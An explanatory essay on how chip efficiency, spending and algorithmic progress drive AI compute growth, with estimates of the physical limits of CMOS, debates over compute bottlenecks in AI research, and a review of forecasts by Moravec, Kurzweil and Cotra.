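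Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size. At very low voltages, transistors leak too much current when off and carry too little when on. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, while present ones use about 0.7. Since Dennard scaling ended, packing in more transistors or running them faster has tended to produce more heat, which is one reason clock speeds stopped rising. The energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years since. The efficiency of leading AI chips has improved faster, doubling about every two years according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*.

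Transistors are now shrinking slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, calls its newest manufacturing generation N2, or 2-nanometre. According to TrendForce (2026), N2 fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than N3E, a version of the previous generation, and up to 20% more on chips that contain only logic circuits, whereas Moore's law would require a doubling. N2 also uses 25% to 30% less power at the same speed.

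Each transistor may also have become more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives an unconfirmed price of $30,000 for an N2 wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from. SemiWiki, a trade forum, puts the 3-nanometre price at about $20,000. If both are right, a transistor costs 25% to 30% more than in the previous generation.

Estimates differ on when transistors stopped getting cheaper. The essay in Asterisk dated this to 2011, but Live in the Future, a technology site, estimates that the cost of a billion transistors fell from $2.77 in 2011 to $0.97 in 2022, then rose to $1.18 at 2 nanometres. Chip makers do not usually publish their prices, so all these figures are uncertain.

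TSMC plans further chip generations, but Semiconductor Engineering (2026) reports that A16 has slipped from late 2026 to 2027. A12 is due in 2029. In an industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues call pessimistic, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, a chip would hold 60% more of them, an increase that takes about 16 months under Moore's law.

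Price-performance has kept rising partly because designers have other ways to improve a chip. For example, the B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. It does about 2.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, which has a single piece, so each B200 piece is only about 10% faster.

Designers can also stack circuits. According to a 2023 essay in Asterisk, stacking and other packaging methods were expected to raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030, and specialised designs to increase speed by up to another factor of ten. Heat is the main obstacle to stacking, and the essay said that even memory, which is already stacked, might not go beyond 12 layers.

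Brooks thinks the end of Moore's law will encourage new designs. When ordinary processors kept doubling in power, they soon overtook unconventional machines such as the Connection Machine, which grew out of MIT's AI laboratory. Graphics processors, from which Nvidia's AI chips developed, were the notable exception. A new design now has more time to earn back its development costs.

### Physical limits

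Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Ordinary logic circuits erase bits all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that chips would reach this limit in 15 to 60 years if their efficiency kept improving at its historical rate. The only way to avoid the limit is reversible computing, in which the inputs can always be reconstructed from the outputs.

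An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation, more than 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But an operation involves many transistors, and a transistor that switched at the minimum energy would make constant errors. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a practical limit for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all present chips. They added up the energy used in switching transistors and in charging the wires between them:

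energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They assumed that a simple operation on 4-bit numbers takes 30 to 3,000 transistor switches, each using 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules. The figure of 30 comes from a multiplying circuit of about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at a time. For the wires, they assumed 0.1 to 0.6 volts and an average length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres. They drew values at random from these ranges many times, and the central result was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes roughly 16 times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

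Ho and colleagues put the chance that efficiency stops improving before it reaches 207 times the H100's at 50%. One standard deviation either way is a factor of five, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency improves 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the 207-fold limit in 16 years, around 2038. The same range in efficiency gives dates from about 2033 to 2043. The estimate does not cover reversible computing, chips that compute with light, or chips that process data inside their memory.

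This limit would not immediately stop compute from getting cheaper, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips of the same efficiency were free, compute would be 11 times cheaper. If they were also 207 times more efficient, it would be about 2,300 times cheaper. That is a rough ceiling on how far price-performance can improve with present technology and electricity prices. At 49% a year, it would take 19 years to reach.

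### Will AI stall when Moore's law ends?

Some writers have argued that AI will stall once Moore's law ends. According to one such essay, in Asterisk, AI improves mainly because developers use more compute, and training runs already take so long that developers cannot extend them much. Growth in compute then has to come from faster chips or more of them. According to the essay, transistors would probably stop shrinking by about 2030, because heat would make smaller ones switch at random and light cannot etch much finer patterns, though other ways of improving chips might take over.

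The essay also argued that slow memory would limit how much companies could gain by buying more chips. Its example was a six-month training run that spends 2.5 months moving data to and from memory. In 20 years, processors had become 90,000 times faster but memory only 30 times faster. If developers would accept at most a doubling of the time spent moving data, compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which the essay said would mean "getting GPT-5 in 2040".

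Compute has already grown far more than that. The largest data centre had the capacity of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and by late 2026 the largest had the capacity of 1.5 million. The argument is mistaken because each added chip comes with its own memory, so a company that buys ten times as many chips also gets ten times as much capacity to move data in and out of memory. The chips still have to exchange data with one another, which could leave more of them idle as their number grows. But among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures, the share of peak speed actually used rose slightly over time.

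In an Effective Altruism Forum essay, a writer named Brian makes a different argument for a slowdown. He accepts that most progress in AI hardware has come from specialised design rather than Moore's law, but argues that such gains run out because developers can make each improvement only once, such as moving from general-purpose processors to graphics processors or rewriting slow instructions by hand. He expects similar slowdowns in algorithms and data, and puts the chance of AGI by 2043 below 5%. Like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, he counts AI as AGI only if it can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

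Tensor cores and 16-bit numbers fit Brian's description of a gain that developers can make only once. But price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, even excluding the benefit of shorter numbers. New sources of improvement have therefore replaced the old ones so far, though they may not always do so.

If price-performance stopped improving tomorrow and spending on training kept growing 3.4-fold a year, training compute would also grow 3.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. A thousandfold increase would take 5.7 years instead of 4.3. After five years, training runs would use about 425 times today's compute instead of 3,125 times.

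The loss might be a little smaller than this. Companies replace old chips partly because new ones are better, so they would keep their chips longer if new ones were no better. They would also have less reason to delay a training run. The best length for a run, according to the formula, would rise from 8.6 to about 11 months if only algorithms were improving. But investors might spend less if they expected computing never to get cheaper.

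Higher spending could make up for a lack of better chips only for a limited time. If price-performance stopped improving, companies would have to raise spending fivefold a year to keep compute growing fivefold a year. If they could increase spending 100-fold before running out of money, electricity or chips, that pace would last 2.9 years, or 3.8 years if price-performance kept improving. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and 100 times that rate would be close to $4 trillion a year.

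Chip progress matters more when spending grows slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Computing power per dollar improves 49% a year, which accounts for about 44% of that growth, compared with 25% of the growth in training compute. Once spending stops rising, nearly all further growth in compute must come from better chips. Ten more years of improvement at 49% would then multiply compute by 54.

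## How far can better algorithms replace hardware?

In the arrival formula, an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. If algorithms improved fast enough, machine intelligence could arrive even if chips stopped improving and companies stopped buying more of them. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. Researchers also disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute, since some algorithms help only on large computers and finding new ones requires experiments that use compute.

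### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed result. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition works out at 1.7-fold a year.

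Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the answer depends on the performance target chosen. Algorithms seem to matter little if the target is easy, because early programs could have reached it with a little more compute. But early programs might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

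Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided relying on a single target. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation to how well the models predicted text:

prediction error = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of text it learned from, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as increasing N and D by a constant percentage each year. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, they could convert these percentages into a reduction in compute. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, and people usually round it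 to threefold.

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If the companies with the most compute also have the best algorithms, it is hard to tell which made their models better. Epoch AI's review of this research, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports one critic's calculation that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

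Ho and colleagues also left out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason through problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* captures some of these gains by combining 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of capability for 179 models. To separate algorithms from compute, it uses three families of Llama models, made by Meta. Models in the same family share their algorithms and data, so comparing them shows how much capability rises with compute alone. The saving is then

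yearly saving in compute = e^(yearly rise in capability at fixed compute ÷ k)

where k measures how strongly capability responds to compute. The central figures are 0.297 for the rise and 0.168 for k, which give a saving of about sixfold a year. But because k is in the exponent, small differences in it have large effects. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20 and gives a fourfold saving, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and gives a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the results run from no saving at all to fiftyfold. Each family contains only four models.

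### Catching up with a model that already exists

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can reproduce a capability after someone else has reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest amount of compute that had been enough to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. From 2023 to 2025, this amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold.

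Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT while using only 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from. So distillation can spread a capability quickly, but it does little to make the capability first appear sooner. Forecasting when machine intelligence will first arrive requires the rate of progress at the frontier, which is probably lower than the rate of progress in catching up.

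The catch-up figures are also very noisy. Among the scores in the weighted average in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly saving ranged from about 9-fold to 30,000-fold. Comparing models released close together can give even more extreme results. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out only a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 244-million-fold. The two companies had probably just chosen to use different amounts of training compute.

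Critics of the MIRI estimate add that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use.

| Estimate | Result held fixed | Yearly saving in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Recognising images as well as AlexNet | 1.7-fold | none |
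| Cunningham and colleagues | Predicting text as well as GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | none |
| Ho and colleagues | Accuracy in predicting text | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Capability in general (a best guess) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

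People inside AI companies can see data that outsiders cannot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year.

If better algorithms increase effective compute between twofold and fiftyfold a year, they alone would close a millionfold gap in 3.5 to 20 years. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, closing the gap would take 2.5 to 6 years. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters most to a forecaster who expects compute to stop growing. Even if compute keeps growing, underestimating that rate can make a forecast wrong by years, as may have happened with Ajeya Cotra's.

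### Gains that appear only at large scale

These calculations assume that algorithms would improve just as fast if compute stood still. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 back to particular inventions. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute.

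The modern model was a transformer, a design that dates from 2017 and is now behind nearly all language models. Earlier developers often used the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. Switching from an LSTM to a transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold saving. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 21.7-fold, so the effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test raised the total to about 76-fold, which was still nearly 300 times too small.

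The gap shrank when they compared larger models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving from the switch to transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, known as Chinchilla scaling, saves another 3.7-fold at that size. Everything else they included saves 2.6-fold:

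352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On a log scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of this total. A steady trend in algorithmic progress could therefore come largely from two inventions whose benefits grew as companies trained larger models. The remaining improvements together give a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or about 9% a year. Chip price-performance has recently improved much faster, at 49% a year.

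The choice of comparison can even make algorithms appear to progress when they do not. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. As these models grow, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% each year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same size, so that advantage does not grow. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% would predict gains that people already using transformers will not get.

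If Gundlach and colleagues are right, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured progress of algorithms. The arrival formula treats the two as separate terms, so if compute growth slowed, machine intelligence would arrive later than the formula suggests. Only another invention as important as the transformer could make up for the lost progress.

The evidence comes from tiny models, however. The largest had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 requires extending the LSTM curve to more than 100,000 times the compute Gundlach and colleagues used for any LSTM. They report that the estimate is sensitive to the curve's slope, and nobody has checked it at full scale. The experiments also leave out post-training and everything invented after 2023.

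Epoch AI thinks better data is another large part of the explanation. Developers once trained models on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily and add text written by other models, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Better data would explain why models kept improving while, according to Epoch AI, training compute grew little. Those gains might continue even if compute stopped growing, although generating text with models takes compute too.

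### Hardware's share of past progress

Ho and colleagues compared the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with the roughly millionfold growth in training compute since 2014. On a log scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. When they estimated how much each factor had reduced prediction errors, compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the reduction. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds a similarly large role for compute at the frontier. Training compute there grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic advances shared by all developers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5.

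*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes more of the progress to algorithms. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on its scale. Algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, just over half of that, but because k is uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

These are shares for compute, most of whose growth came from higher spending. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, separate the two. They estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold:

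1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11-fold growth in effective compute a year

On a log scale, better hardware accounts for 17% of this growth, investment for 38% and algorithms for 45%. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, hardware's share falls to 11%.

Other fields of computing have also gained from both better hardware and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues describe a study of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Between about 2001 and 2020, hardware became 20 times faster and algorithms 9 times faster, which together made solving these problems 180 times faster. For a harder version of the problem, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, algorithms became 50 times faster and the combined improvement was 1,000 times.

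Another group tested programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. They ran programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, which suggests that hardware and algorithms mattered about equally.

But the programmers of 2019 had faster computers to work on than those of 1999. A comment on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever algorithms would never have existed if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers find them by trial and error and could not have afforded the trials. Hardware's direct share of the gains can therefore greatly understate how much progress depended on it. Neither the measured gains nor the opinions that Grace and colleagues collected can show what researchers would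 have discovered with slower computers.

### When software is the last piece

If good algorithms can come long after the hardware to run them, hardware may pile up in the meantime. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that machine intelligence would then arrive later but more abruptly.

Suppose the world's AI chips could run a million copies of a machine intelligence in 2030, but the software isn't ready until 2035. If the chips' total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be 98 times as large by 2035. The first working program could then run as 98 million copies as soon as its owners had access to the chips. If the software had been ready in 2030, the number of copies would have grown from one million to 98 million over five years, giving people some time to adapt.

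Smaller overhangs have already existed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The computers of 2020 could therefore have trained a much better model if anyone had known how and had the right data. But if gpt-oss-20b was trained partly on the outputs of larger models, the compute for those models was also necessary, and the overhang was smaller than it looks.

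An overhang can keep growing only while companies keep buying chips. If software stopped improving, investors might lose interest and old chips would wear out without being replaced. A large overhang is also less likely if researchers need large experiments to discover better algorithms, because the software would then tend to arrive soon after the hardware.

### Does research on algorithms need compute?

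AI research uses labour and compute. People, and increasingly AI systems, think of ideas, write programs and interpret results, and they use compute to run experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour helps little once compute runs short. At zero, extra labour is useless without more compute, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels.

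The difference becomes very large when labour is plentiful. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute. Its research effort rises 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, but only about doubles if the elasticity is 0.5. In the second case, research effort would rise only slightly further, however much more labour the company added.

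Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, which suggests that compute can replace labour. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two inputs substitutes.

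This method treats an experiment of a given size as equally useful however large the leading models are. But an idea that helps a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to full scale. So Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that counts how many training runs a company can afford at close to the size of the largest models. Those runs have grown so much that each has become more expensive relative to wages, even though compute has become cheaper. This version gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

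The data are not enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

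The first result, 2.58, is not secure either. It falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 indicates complements, while a value above 1 indicates substitutes. Still, 0.89 is too close to 1 to rule out either.

### Could AI improve itself without more chips?

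The elasticity matters most if AI systems take over AI research. They might do so before they can do nearly all other intellectual work, and could then speed up the remaining progress toward machine intelligence. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI systems, which find further improvements even faster. Once this process had started, hardware would have little influence on when machine intelligence arrived.

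Whitfill and Wu describe the process with an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

speed of improvement = constant × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and F is the research effort that labour and compute produce together. The exponent φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

Once AI can do the work of human researchers, a fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A. If labour can replace compute, F also eventually grows in proportion to A, which makes the speed of improvement proportional to A^(φ + λ). Progress explodes if φ + λ exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this possible, though the evidence is mixed.

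If labour and compute are complements, the number of chips limits how high F can rise. Progress then explodes only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because discoveries would then make later ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion. An elasticity of substitution of 2.58 therefore leaves a software-only explosion possible, while one near zero makes it very unlikely.

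In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) adds that AI must improve in both capability and efficiency. Models must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, because the tasks they can't do limit overall progress. For example, no number of first-year students could match one outstanding researcher. Models must also do more with each unit of compute. Otherwise, with a fixed stock of chips, each task gets less compute as models take on more tasks.

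For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli estimates how many doublings come from one doubling of total research effort. An explosion requires both numbers to be above 1. His estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain inputs, 49% of the draws led to an explosion.

The result depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Whether AI could accelerate without more chips therefore depends heavily on whether algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year, which is disputed. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. If either is a serious bottleneck, the 49% estimate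 is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much advances in AI now speed up AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. Based on how much AI companies say their engineers have sped up, they estimate that each point now adds around 9%. This figure appears to be rising, so it could pass 15% later. But the estimate is rough, and engineers who write code faster do not necessarily make discoveries faster.

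Epoch AI expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. A researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 said that many ideas that look good in small tests disappoint in large ones. Other ideas help only at scale. For instance, teaching a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of effort. Automated AI researchers could get around the bottleneck if they learned to predict the results of large experiments from small ones better than people can, or if they improved models mainly through better data. The review gives about a 15% chance that automated AI research would make software 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

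## How have forecasts built on hardware trends fared?

For decades, forecasters have used trends in computing to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. The best-known predicted dates are still in the future, so they can't be checked yet, but the inputs to the forecasts are easier to check. Every forecaster had to estimate how much computing power machine intelligence needs. Most also had to predict how fast computing would get cheaper, and later forecasters predicted spending and progress in algorithms as well.

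### Forecasts from the brain's speed

In 1998, Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to match his estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 instructions per second, in the 2020s. At the price of an H100, that many operations per second cost about $3,000 in 2022. If price-performance then improved by 49% a year, the cost fell to $1,000 in about 2025. However, an H100 reaches its top speed only on its specialised tensor cores, and Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind. His hardware forecast has come true on time if specialised hardware counts.

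According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast that also reviews earlier ones, Moravec predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that AGI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Some readers of the book dispute the first date and say he predicted only that a personal computer would match the brain's computing power in about 40 years.

Moravec was wrong about what people would pay for. He thought supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match the brain by about 2008, but that nobody would dedicate a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to doing what any person can do. He therefore expected AI research to wait until computing became cheap. AI companies have since spent far more than the price of such a machine on single training runs.

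Bostrom, also writing in 1998, made a case for superhuman AI before 2033. He estimated that it would need between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. In a later postscript, he explained that he was presenting one side of the argument and that he thought the probability of superhuman AI before 2033 was below 50%.

In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain does 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He held that computing had grown smoothly through wars and depressions, and he assumed that computing per dollar would double every year. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020, and a computer to pass for a person in long typed conversations by 2029. Hardware is far behind that schedule. Even in 2022, 2 × 10^16 operations per second took 20 H100 chips, which cost about $600,000. His 2029 forecast could still turn out right, but not because hardware became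 as cheap as he expected.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, arrived at a similar date, 2028, by the same method.

| Forecaster | Year made | Computing assumed | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000 | 2020s, for the hardware |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second | Before 2033 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 | 2029 |
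| Legg | About 2000 | The brain's operations per second | 2028 |
| Cotra | 2020 | About 10^35 FLOP for training, with 2020 algorithms | 2052 (median) |
| Davidson | 2023 | 10^36 FLOP for training, with 2022 algorithms | About 2040 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says forecasts based on hardware trends have a surprisingly good record, because Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg seem to have done better than most people of their time would have. But it judges their dates against current forecasts, which could also be wrong. People are also more likely to remember an old forecast when its date has come to look plausible. Someone who used the same method in 1980 to predict machine intelligence by 2000 would probably not be listed with them. Nor are the forecasts independent, since they all extrapolate the same trend to an estimate of the brain's computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence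 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can tell how often predictions of this kind come true.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She asked how much compute it would take to train an AI system, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how fast a computer must be to run one. In her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her figures were still "very much in flux".

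Since nobody knows how much training such a system would need, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does while a person grows up, adjusted for less efficient algorithms | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
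| Medium horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting hours to weeks | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors implies | 10% |

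The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. They share a formula:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per trial × number of trials

The horizon is the length of a trial, meaning how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. If a network uses 10^16 FLOP per second of experience and needs 10^15 trials, training takes 10^31 FLOP with one-second trials and about 4 × 10^34 with one-hour trials. If the network could learn only from projects lasting a year, training would take more than 10^38 FLOP.

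Cotra derived a range of possible compute requirements from each anchor and used the weights to combine these ranges into a single probability distribution. She then projected how much compute the largest training run could use in each future year. Her probability that transformative AI would be possible by a given year was the share of the distribution below that year's projected amount.

For her projection, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025, and the amount to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy. She assumed that economy would grow 3% a year.

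For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition, where the compute needed had halved every 16 months. The time needed for linear programming with whole numbers had halved every 13 months. She assumed slower progress towards a transformative system, with the compute required halving every three years for the short-horizon anchor and every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor. She chose slower rates because researchers had worked directly on image recognition and linear programming, with clear measures of success, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system, and because such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also capped the total improvement, for example at about a hundredfold by 2100 for the lifetime anchor.

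Cotra's draft forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Two years after the draft, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

### Where the inputs went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) revisited Cotra's forecast six years later. He considers a median in the 2050s no longer plausible, and attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but later estimates put the rate at about 200%, or threefold. She and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines raw compute with algorithmic progress, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

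| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.32-fold a year | 1.35- to 1.49-fold a year |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Growth in that cost after 2025 | 1.4-fold a year | Up to 3.5-fold a year so far |
| Length of training runs | No growth | 1.4-fold a year since 2020 |
| Algorithms | About 1.3-fold a year | About threefold a year, though disputed |

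Cotra predicted the price of computing well. Her estimate of spending in 2025 was also close, considering that spending was growing several-fold a year when she made it. She expected growth to slow sharply after 2025, but there is little sign of that yet.

John Crox made these comparisons in a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, using data from Epoch AI. Davidson kept Cotra's approach to estimating how much training would be required, but added the possibility that AI would speed up research on algorithms and chips. This moved the forecast date earlier, to about 2040, or 2043 by Alexander's account.

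Crox's own figures for growth are further apart than those in Alexander's summary: 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model, against about 12-fold in reality. The arrival formula suggests that the lower figure is a better description of what Cotra had assumed, too. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which left a gap of about 12 powers of ten to her central requirement:

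| Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 12 | 2032 |

Steady 2.5-fold growth gives a date close to Cotra's median, while 3.6-fold growth gives a date ten years earlier than the median. Cotra may have projected growth that started near 3.6-fold and slowed later.

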